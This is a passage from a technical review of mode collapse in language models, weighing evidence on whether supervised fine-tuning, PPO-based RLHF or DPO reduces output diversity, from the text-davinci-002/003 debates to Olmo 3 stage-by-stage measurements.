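Because the equation multiplies each advantage by the outcome's current probability, a common outcome's lead over a rarer one can grow even when both have the same reward. Suppose outcomes A and B both have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 50% and 30%, while C has a reward of zero and a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The products are 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so A's lead over B grows.

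Solving the equations for this example shows that by the time C has fallen to 1%, A has about 78% of the probability and B about 21%. The model has learned to avoid the bad outcome but has also lost some variety among the good ones.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that it doesn't depend on unequal rewards. This is slightly overstated, because if every outcome had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. The effect requires some worse outcome, and it slows down as that outcome disappears. Their abstract gives a different rule, in which the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that rule, A and B would keep their original ratio.

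Their theorem does not directly describe RLHF with a KL penalty. They write that the equation holds with or without KL regularization as long as the objective is still expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. With the original model as the reference, the optimum for this example would keep A and B at their starting ratio of 5 to 3. Sinha and colleagues say elsewhere that a KL penalty counteracts the collapse but has to be tuned carefully. So PPO may narrow a model's output early in training, then gradually restore some balance if the penalty is strong enough and training continues long enough.

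Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. According to slides titled *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, the method suits algorithms without a separate value function, so it isn't a replacement for PPO. It also needs a count of how often each outcome occurs, which is easy to get for molecules or final answers but harder for stories, because they almost never repeat word for word.

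### FeedME and PPO compared

The two methods differ in how they use human judgment:

| | FeedME | PPO, as used for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Human demonstrations and existing models' samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 | The current model's responses to customer prompts, scored by a reward model |
| Low-rated samples | Left out | Made less likely when they score below expectation |
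| On-policy sampling (from the model in training) | No, the dataset stays fixed during fine-tuning | Yes, with new responses for every batch |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | None mentioned by OpenAI | KL penalty towards an SFT model, with β = 0.02 |

These differences could make PPO's outputs either more or less varied than FeedME's. New samples let PPO keep strengthening a response the model already favors, but its KL penalty limits this, a restraint FeedME may lack.

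### Tests of FeedME-style training against PPO

OpenAI's model index led some people to ask how much reinforcement learning mattered, since text-davinci-002 worked well without it. Dubois and colleagues mention this doubt in *AlpacaFarm*, their paper introducing a cheap way to compare training methods.

Dubois and colleagues started with LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with responses. The tuned model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. The researchers used 13 simulated annotators, which were commercial language models with different prompts, to choose the better response in each pair. They reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

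The methods they tested included "Binary FeedME", which continues SFT on the preferred response from each pair. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs and had another 20,000 instructions available for reinforcement learning. They then compared each model's responses to 805 test instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

PPO raised the tuned model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%. Dubois and colleagues found it the most effective of the training methods they studied, ahead of Binary FeedME. When they repeated the work with real human feedback, the methods ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models they had not trained themselves.

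This is good evidence that PPO can improve quality more than imitating preferred responses does. It doesn't show which method preserves more variety, because a win rate compares only one response from each method per instruction.

Binary FeedME is also much less selective than OpenAI's FeedME could have been. It keeps one response from every pair, even when both are poor, whereas OpenAI could have drawn many samples and kept only those rated 7. If answer A makes up 40% of the samples, both responses in a pair will be A 16% of the time, and exactly one will be A 48% of the time. Even if annotators always preferred A, it would make up only 64% of the chosen responses, or 52% after the random reversals.

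SuperHF, a method from 2023, trains a model on the reward model's top choice from each batch and adds a KL term. If each batch has 16 responses and the reward model always scores A highest, A will be chosen 99.97% of the time, even though it began with a probability of only 40%. Without the KL term, training on those choices would remove nearly all the variety in a single round, with no PPO involved.

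## Comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 and their base model

The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a more direct test of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained that model with PPO from the same base model as text-davinci-002. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture tried some of janus's prompts on both models. They published the results as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* and said they were "confident but not certain".

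### The number prompts

The researchers compared the two tuned models with code-davinci-002, using five prompts:

1. janus's original request for a random integer between 0 and 100.
2. Another of janus's prompts, in which a person asks a friendly AI assistant to think of a random integer in the same range.
3. A new question that asks for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100.
4. A Python session that prints a random integer from 1 to 100.
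5. A command-line session that does the same with a shell command.

Each prompt stops where a number should come next, so one token is enough to show a model's preferences. The researchers calculated the entropy from the probabilities of the integers 0 to 100. For the upper limit of their error bars, they assumed the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over all other tokens.

On the first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not favor 97 as text-davinci-002 did. On the third, the base model had the lowest entropy, whereas it would have had the highest if instruction training always narrowed a model's output. Across the other four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

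The third prompt is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the researchers later noted, text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer it with an integer. Suppose the model gave 95% of its probability to a line break and divided the rest evenly among the 101 integers. Its true entropy would be about 0.6 bits, but the bar would reach about 15 bits, because the calculation allows for the 95% being spread over some 50,000 tokens. A reader could not tell from the plot whether the model was nearly certain or had almost no preference.

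The choice of prompts also made a consistent pattern less likely. Two of the remaining four are code sessions, and janus had already found that a Python session flattened text-davinci-002's distribution. The researchers noted that these two sessions don't look like instruction data. Their early attempts to reword them as questions and answers did not produce mode collapse. This is better evidence that the behavior depends on details of the prompt.

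Four prompts are too few to rule out an average effect. If instruction training lowered entropy on 70% of prompts, four randomly chosen prompts would all show a drop only about 24% of the time.

The researchers agreed that text-davinci-002's training seemed to have caused mode collapse on janus's two prompts. Their results support janus's observation and show that a model trained with PPO need not have the same preference. They thought the KL penalty might explain this difference, but they assumed that the penalty ties the model to the base model, whereas in OpenAI's published method it ties the model to an SFT model.

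### The greentext ending in davinci

The researchers also gave davinci the opening of one of janus's greentext stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot. They ended the excerpt just after the narrator reminds another character that machines are not people and have no rights. As far as they could tell, nobody in the story had mentioned leaving by that point.

The researchers listed ten completions from a model with no instruction training, sampled at a temperature of 0.3. In six of them, someone leaves within five lines. Three others get stuck repeating the same few sentences, and one does neither. janus had treated the early exit as a sign of what instruction training had done to text-davinci-002, but this model often wrote it too. The researchers concluded that it is risky to judge how unlikely an ending is from one model's responses.

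That is a fair criticism, but with six out of only ten samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The low temperature also exaggerates davinci's preferences. At 0.3, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two tokens become about 79% and 21%, and the effect compounds over a sentence.

The opening also matters because it ends in the middle of a disagreement, and walking out is a natural way to end one. If text-davinci-002 wrote part of the opening, davinci was continuing a story that the tuned model had already steered. The post also lists no greentexts from text-davinci-003 or from code-davinci-002, the actual base model of both tuned models, so it doesn't show how the frequency of the ending differed among the three.

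The three repetitive completions show a problem with using confidence to measure collapse. A model that repeats four sentences forever is nearly certain of every token, so davinci would look severely collapsed in those samples by token entropy alone. The repetition comes from a familiar weakness of base models at low temperatures, not from training on human feedback.

### The argument against inheritance

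The researchers then used text-davinci-003 to argue against the inheritance hypothesis, the idea that text-davinci-002 had copied its repetitive answers from RLHF models. text-davinci-003 was an RLHF model, but they did not find mode collapse in it. They inferred that samples from RLHF models generally do not show mode collapse, and that some other part of text-davinci-002's training probably caused its collapse.

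This inference is weak because OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March 2022 and text-davinci-003 more than eight months later. If RLHF models supplied some of the FeedME samples, they were earlier models, perhaps the PPO models in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI built those on GPT-3, a different base model from text-davinci-003's, and probably used different reward models and training data. The researchers allowed for some of this by adding "at least in text-davinci-003" to their claim about RLHF samples.

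Text-davinci-003 can still be weak evidence about the earlier RLHF models, because OpenAI said it had trained all its PPO models in a similar way. Suppose someone thinks the earlier models were equally likely to favor 97 or not, and that text-davinci-003 would lack this preference 60% of the time if they did and 80% of the time if they didn't. Learning that text-davinci-003 lacks the preference should then lower the probability that the earlier models favored 97 from 50% to 43%. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible values would give a modest change.

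The conclusion could be right even though the argument for it is weak, since fine-tuning can make a model overconfident with no RLHF model involved.

### Gwern's objection from poetry

The writer Gwern replied in the comments that the post had not shown that janus was wrong about mode collapse. In Gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002, most obviously in poetry. Gwern had spent several hours writing waka, a traditional kind of Japanese verse, with both models. text-davinci-002 varied its topics easily and could switch to other forms, while text-davinci-003 did not produce one usable poem and wrote verse that Gwern compared to greeting cards.

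According to Gwern, almost everyone who generated more than a few poems with text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT noticed that the models kept rhyming after users told them not to, and sometimes wrote that they had stopped. Gwern suspected that janus was "right for the wrong reasons", having identified a real effect with examples that happened not to replicate.

Gwern also pointed out that measuring token entropy would miss a collapse like the wedding parties. Gwern compared this to a chess game between a grandmaster and a weak player, in which the grandmaster may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win.

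The poetry complaint includes a further problem, which a test on one prompt would miss even if it measured whole responses. Let X be the form of poem that a user requests and Y the form that the model writes. The mutual information

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

measures how much the request influences the result. Suppose that users ask for four forms equally often. A model that always obeys has an H(Y) of 2 bits and an H(Y | X) of zero, so I(X; Y) is 2 bits. A model that always writes rhymed quatrains has zero for all three. For any single request, both models are completely predictable. The difference appears only when someone compares their responses to different requests.

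Gwern was asked whether text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had both collapsed, but on different prompts, and answered that text-davinci-002 was less "stubborn". It wrote mediocre poems by default, but a better prompt or a few examples usually fixed that, whereas these helped less with text-davinci-003. Gwern tentatively ranked the models from most to least varied as davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but had not used code-davinci-002 enough to rank it.

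Gwern is an experienced user, but gave no counts and knew which model had written each poem. Some of the wider complaints are about ChatGPT, and another commenter suggested that its longer prompts or hidden system prompt might contribute to what they describe. Impressions can also change. Gwern at first found GPT-4's poetry easy to steer but later withdrew the praise, unsure whether OpenAI's updates had made the model worse or the praise had been too generous.

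Gwern has suggested elsewhere that the rhyming arose because most labelers are not poetry enthusiasts and find rhyme easier to judge than free verse. They would therefore prefer rhymed poems, and the reward model would learn that preference. This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself explain a difference between the two models, because the same labelers might also have given more 7s to rhymed poems when OpenAI collected data for FeedME. The explanation also requires that PPO exaggerated the preference more than FeedME's filter did.

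The post's author replied that the experiments were not meant to show that the mode collapse results were wrong. They were left over from a search for clear examples for an interpretability project, which would have studied the model's internal workings. The author agreed that mode collapse is hard to measure, and mentioned the failed attempt to compare completions using OpenAI's embedding model.

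The failure isn't evidence against embeddings in general. A distance between two completions means little without a baseline, such as the typical distance between a base model's completions of the same prompt, and the author didn't mention one. For example, if the embeddings are scaled to length 1, two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are still about 0.45 apart, out of a maximum of 2.

The author and Gwern also disagreed about whether RLHF needs special measures to prevent collapse. The author doubted it, citing a passing remark by Anthropic that the KL penalty may not matter. Gwern answered that OpenAI had needed to mix in some of GPT-3's original training data, which works much like a KL penalty. The author accepted that this data probably affected the final model more than the choice of SFT model did.

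### Calibration in GPT-4

Just after the Conjecture researchers wrote their post, OpenAI published a result that favored Gwern's side, and the researchers added it to the post before the comments began. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's base model is highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time.

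OpenAI grouped the answer choices by the probability GPT-4 gave them and plotted how often the choices in each group were correct. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after later training, which included RLHF. On the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams, the two versions did equally well on average, which suggests that the training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

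The Conjecture researchers treated this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy, and also conceded that heavily over-optimized models have low entropy. But poor calibration and low entropy are different things. Suppose that a model's first choice among four answers is correct 70% of the time, and that it divides the remaining probability evenly:

| Probability given to the first choice | Calibration | Entropy |
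|---|---|---|
| 70% | Correct | 1.36 bits |
| 97% | Overconfident by 27 points | 0.24 bits |
| 43% | Underconfident by 27 points | 1.89 bits |

Calibration is equally poor in the last two rows, but entropy falls in one and rises in the other. OpenAI reports only the loss of calibration in its text. We could infer little about stories from even a large fall in entropy on these questions, since a multiple-choice question has one correct answer and a story prompt has many good ones.

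The result also can't isolate the effect of PPO. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, used additional classifiers to reward suitable refusals, and mentions extra SFT data. It withholds the details of its training method and doesn't report the calibration of an intermediate model that had received only SFT.

A later paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), does include the intermediate stage. It tests the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or PPO. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

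*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference to the training loss, which rewards accurate probabilities in pretraining and SFT but not in DPO. This supports the suspicion that training on preferences damages calibration in a way that ordinary SFT does not. However, it is only indirect evidence about text-davinci-003, because that model was trained with PPO instead of DPO and the study measured calibration, not variety.

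### Hamilton's stories

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models to see whether the models could write as different kinds of people. The models were davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The study didn't include text-davinci-002 or any base model, so it can't compare FeedME with PPO or show how much variety instruction training removed.

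The prompts described an author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, and varied the audience and the type of story. Each of these six features had three settings, which for most features included "not specified", and the instruction had two phrasings. That makes 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 combinations, and each model wrote one story per combination. Hamilton sampled at a temperature of 1 and limited each story to 400 tokens.

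Hamilton then used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by their vocabulary and meaning. It found no coherent topic in most stories from the two older models. It found many more topics in the stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, including one defined by the words "kofi, tree, village, man", because these stories were similar enough to form recognizable groups, not because they were more varied. Hamilton read some of them to check, and found that gpt-3.5-turbo kept using names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary whatever kind of author the prompt described.

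The number of topics would be a poor measure without this check, because a model that wrote the same story every time would produce a single topic. The study also has only one story per model for each exact prompt, so it measures sameness across prompts and not how much repeated answers to one prompt vary. Sameness across prompts is close to what Gwern had complained about, since a model that ignores the requested author resembles one that ignores the requested form of poem.

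In Hamilton's results, davinci-instruct-beta, which was trained with only SFT, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with PPO, look similar, and the clear change comes with gpt-3.5-turbo. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which describes increasing degrees of mode collapse in successive versions of GPT-3. If PPO always caused this kind of repetition, it should have appeared in text-davinci-003.

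Hamilton suspected that "overalignment" had made gpt-3.5-turbo's output less varied. But OpenAI had trained that model further for conversation, so the study can't show whether the cause was more RLHF, new dialogue examples or something else. The similarity between the other two models is also hard to interpret, because text-davinci-003 has a newer base model that could have hidden a loss of variety.

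*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a paper on repetitive stories by language models, still cites Hamilton's study, among others, for the statement that mode collapse was first observed in language models after SFT and RLHF came into use. The order of events is correct, but Hamilton's experiment can't show which of the two methods caused the collapse.

### What else differed between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

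Any comparison of the two models also includes differences that have nothing to do with the choice between FeedME and PPO. OpenAI published few details about them:

| | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2022 | November 2022 |
| Human feedback | Demonstrations and samples rated 7 out of 7 | Comparisons for the reward model, and probably demonstrations for SFT; some of it may have been newer |
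| Starting checkpoint (the saved model from which the final training began) | Probably code-davinci-002 | Not published; perhaps an SFT model, a FeedME model or text-davinci-002 itself |
| Amount of training | Not published | Not published |
| Protection against drift | None mentioned | Probably a KL penalty, and perhaps some original training text |

The two models may also differ in other ways. OpenAI could have used different prompts, chosen each model's final version by a different standard, or trained the shared base model on more text before tuning text-davinci-003. A commenter in another discussion raised the last possibility, but no public evidence confirms it.

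To see why this matters, write H(a, d, s, n) for the entropy of a model's outputs after training with algorithm a, on data d, from starting checkpoint s, for n steps. The available comparison is

H(PPO, d₃, s₃, n₃) − H(FeedME, d₂, s₂, n₂)

where the subscripts 2 and 3 refer to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The effect of the algorithm alone would be

H(PPO, d, s, n) − H(FeedME, d, s, n)

with the same values in both terms. Suppose that PPO lowers the entropy on a number prompt by 1 bit compared with FeedME, while newer and more varied data raise it by 2 bits. text-davinci-003 would then have 1 bit more entropy than text-davinci-002, and PPO would appear to have increased the variety that it had actually reduced. The same problem affects Gwern's comparison. PPO might have had little effect on poetry if OpenAI had added thousands of rhymed poems to the later model's data.

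The meaning of the comparison depends on which checkpoint text-davinci-003 was trained from. If it began as code-davinci-002 with ordinary SFT, the comparison is between two alternative ways of tuning a base model. If it began as text-davinci-002, the comparison shows the effect of applying PPO after FeedME, and text-davinci-003's lack of a preference for 97 would mean that the later training removed it.

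Comparing a tuned model with the base model, code-davinci-002, can show that their entropy differs, but not which part of the tuning caused the difference. The data are therefore consistent with both the Conjecture researchers' number results and Gwern's experience with poems. text-davinci-003 could be more varied than text-davinci-002 when choosing a number and less varied when writing poems, and neither result would measure the effect of PPO.

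### The withdrawal of the models

Nobody outside OpenAI can now settle the matter by running more prompts. The base model, code-davinci-002, was the first to become hard to access. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut the model down three days later. Some users complained about the short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, and OpenAI promised to keep supporting the model for researchers.

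AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticizes the arrangement because researchers had to fill out a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". The article also explains that a newer model is no substitute, because if a researcher repeats an experiment on one and gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original study was flawed.

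The special access continued after the public shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption on 2 June, more than two months later. The continued access probably explains why OpenAI lists the model twice, with a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the original davinci on that same day in January, as it had announced on 6 July 2023. An email to customers, reproduced on OpenAI's forum as *PSA*, also lists davinci-instruct-beta, so two of the three models in Hamilton's study were gone before it was published in March 2024. Hamilton didn't specify which version of gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the other stories. On 13 September 2024, OpenAI shut down the March and June 2023 versions.

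A few customers could use the models for longer through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Legacy models* gives 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, but only customers who had set up a model before 6 July 2023 could use it until then.

OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for code-davinci-002 (the base model), text-davinci-002 (FeedME) and text-davinci-003 (PPO). This single model could not reproduce a comparison of the three. OpenAI scheduled it for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

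## Controlled experiments on where output diversity is lost

OpenAI's models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell which part of training narrowed their output. Researchers can get a clearer answer by measuring diversity before and after each training stage, either in models they train themselves or in models whose developer released a copy after every stage.

### Early measurements of SFT and RLHF

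Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of summarizing Reddit posts, all built on the language model LLaMA 7B:

- An SFT model learned from posts with human-written summaries.
- In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model wrote 16 summaries and a reward model picked one.
- In RLHF, PPO trained the SFT model against a reward model, with a KL penalty of 0.05 towards the SFT model.

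The reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for OpenAI's summarizer. Best-of-16 is a useful control because it uses a reward model without changing the language model.

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1 and used three scores. The first counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. The second compares the summaries' Sentence-BERT embeddings. The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to classify whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, and more contradictions give a higher score.

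By the first two scores, repeated summaries of the same post were much less varied after RLHF than after SFT, but the NLI score showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also compared single summaries of different posts and found that RLHF reduced diversity only slightly. The scale on their chart of embedding scores for this comparison runs only from 0.70 to 0.78.

Best-of-16 was about as varied as SFT across posts, or more so, by the first two scores, so using a reward model can't fully explain the drop under PPO. The chart for repeated summaries of one post omits best-of-16, although that is where a filter like FeedME's would narrow the output most.

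Kirk and colleagues believed they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF causes mode collapse across different inputs, a hypothesis they credited to janus. They tested a model trained with RLHF, unlike janus's main example, text-davinci-002. They left the base model out of these comparisons, so the results show how PPO differs from SFT but not how much variety SFT had already removed.

The same comparison on instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their diversity scores suit short texts and that the longer responses of RLHF models distort the scores. Another possible reason is that the models came from AlpacaFarm, where the SFT model had learned from responses by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those responses were already alike, the SFT model could have learned to give similar responses too, leaving less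 diversity for PPO to remove.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a higher KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Over the range they tested, however, raising the penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and their variety for a given post. The decline can't continue indefinitely, because with a large enough penalty the best solution is the SFT model itself.

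O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) studied each step of a typical pipeline in the workshop paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. An alternative version of the abstract, titled *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, gives ChatGPT's tendency to repeat the same few jokes as an example of the problem.

O'Mahony and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open base models. They fine-tuned the versions with 2.8 billion and 70 million parameters for one pass over the "helpful" part of Anthropic's human feedback data. They also trained the larger model on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO). They measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of generated text, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

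Later papers have cited this study for different conclusions. *SED-SFT* (2026) cites it to argue that SFT causes mode collapse by driving a model towards the one response it is given. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites it to argue that diversity is lost at the reward step in creative tasks. Both could be partly right if each step reduces a different type of diversity.

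### Direct preference optimization

DPO has the same target as RLHF with a KL penalty, but needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training. It begins with the formula for PPO's optimum, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt

When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the constant cancels. DPO puts the remaining difference into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

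loss = −E[ log σ(u) ], where u = β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and π_ref is the model before DPO. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

DPO can therefore exaggerate a preference just as PPO can. With β at 0.1, a 60% preference among labelers again becomes a split of about 98 to 2 between two answers that started out equally likely. If every labeler prefers the same answer, widening the gap between the two probabilities always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training ends.

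DPO resembles PPO in its target and FeedME in its use of a fixed dataset. Unlike FeedME, it also trains directly against rejected responses.

### The Olmo 3 lineages

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters, including the base model. The other 12 belong to three lineages:

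| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million responses with written-out reasoning, from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 pairs | Automatically checked rewards, about 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | Starts from Think-SFT; about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | About 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
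| RL-Zero | None | None | Applied directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths |

The 15 tasks cover summarization, programming, reasoning, following instructions, writing stories, and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. They removed the written-out reasoning from the Think models' responses, so those models' scores cover only the final answers.

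Their main measure is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of each pair of responses. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Identical responses have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 1.

They also calculated the Vendi score, which turns the similarities into an effective number of different responses. It is 1 if all 16 responses are identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, the score is about 1.26.

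### Losses at each stage

The table gives the average change in embedding distance over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

For a single prompt, the average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

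The 38% loss for Instruct means that Instruct-SFT kept 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT, which had kept only 38%, so this second round of SFT raised diversity by 24 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues report that it recovered a median of 40% of what Think-SFT had lost, and attribute this to the wider range of sources in the Instruct data.

DPO removed more from Instruct partly because more remained after SFT. It removed about 11% of what remained in Think (4 of 38 points) and 37% in Instruct (23 of 62). The difference is smaller proportionally but still large.

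Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's gradient is proportional to the reward gap between the two responses, and that this gap is small in a model that has already collapsed. That does not match the DPO loss. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−u) ∇u, where u is the gap in implicit reward, so the weight on a pair is σ(−u). At the start of training, u is zero and the weight is one half for every pair, and the weight then shrinks as the gap grows.

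The averages for RL also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The type of reward also matters. Among the RL-Zero models, the one rewarded for following instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the one rewarded for working code retained 88%.

Written-out reasoning did not cause the Think models to give similar answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made these models answer without it, diversity hardly changed on most tasks, although accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. The largest exception was story writing, where the average distance rose by 0.046.

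### Wrong answers and narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will often seem less varied, because wrong answers can differ in many ways. Nobody would want that variety back. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated the average distance twice for tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses (Dₐ) and once for the correct ones only (D_c). The share of the loss that reflects narrowing among correct answers is

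(D_c of the base model − D_c of the trained model) / (Dₐ of the base model − Dₐ of the trained model)

Suppose that Dₐ falls from 0.40 to 0.15 and D_c from 0.25 to 0.10. The drops are 0.25 and 0.15, so 60% of the loss remains when only correct answers count. The other 40% comes from the removal of wrong answers. The actual shares varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
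|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Math problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Less than 10% |

The HumanEval figure may be too low, since text embeddings can miss similarities in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. By this measure, the Think model's correct solutions scored 0.53 for diversity on HumanEval. They contrast this with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but that score comes from MBPP, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

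When a model's correct answers become less varied, a user gains less from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%. Much of that gap arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time.

Two models with similar accuracy give a fairer comparison. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on math were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting improved its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

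### Different words for the same meaning

The diversity measures conflict most clearly in story writing. From the base model to Think, the stories became more varied in wording, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but much more alike in meaning, with the average embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

Comments under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* had warned of this kind of sameness. However, distinct word sequences may have increased partly because the trained model no longer repeats itself as base models do at low temperatures.

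The stories also improved. A language model judge preferred those from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity in story writing but won only about half of their comparisons with it. Their training did not reward good stories, so it did little to change how they wrote them.

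Embedding distance can also miss differences. The NLI score still showed more contradictions than implications between the trained models' stories, which suggests that the stories described different events. Stories with a low embedding distance may therefore share a style or subject without sharing a plot.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looks at features that embeddings may not capture, such as how a story opens and how its emotions rise and fall. Variety in these features collapsed even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. A model can therefore pass a diversity test based on vocabulary or embeddings and still write stories that open and develop in the same way.

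### Limits of the Olmo 3 results

The Olmo 3 study follows diversity through a known series of stages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training data because the two SFT stages used different data and started from different models. A cleaner test would train the base model separately on each dataset. In their results, Karouzos and colleagues write only that where diversity collapses "co-varies with data composition", but they conclude more firmly that the data determine it.

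The shared origin also weakens another of their findings. They describe the similar final diversity of the two lineages as a floor that the choice of data does not change. But Instruct had already passed through Think-SFT, so the two lineages are not independent evidence of such a floor.

The 62% loss in Think-SFT also cannot be attributed to supervised training alone, because one of its two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek-R1's answers were already narrow, Think-SFT may have learned that narrowness from them. This is similar to the inheritance hypothesis about text-davinci-002, although DeepSeek-R1 is best known for training on automatically checked answers rather than human preferences.

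The RL results are also a poor guide to PPO as OpenAI used it. The Olmo 3 developers used a version of GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The rewards were verifiable, meaning they came from automatic checks instead of a model of human preferences, and there was no KL penalty.

Diversity rose after RL in Think and fell after RL in Instruct, and neither RL stage used a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without the penalty can partly reverse an earlier loss of diversity, but without a matching run that used the penalty, the effect of omitting it is unknown.

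All the models have 7 billion parameters and come from one family, so the percentages may not apply to larger models such as OpenAI's. The study also used a temperature of 0.6, while Olmo's developers recommend 1 for the base model. The base model's responses are therefore probably more varied in normal use, and training could reduce diversity by more than the study found.

### Evidence that SFT can increase diversity

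Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT with enough data moves a model's diversity towards that of the training examples, whether the model starts out too narrow or too varied. They therefore dispute that SFT inherently narrows a model.

Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt match:

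C(π) = Σₐ π(a)²

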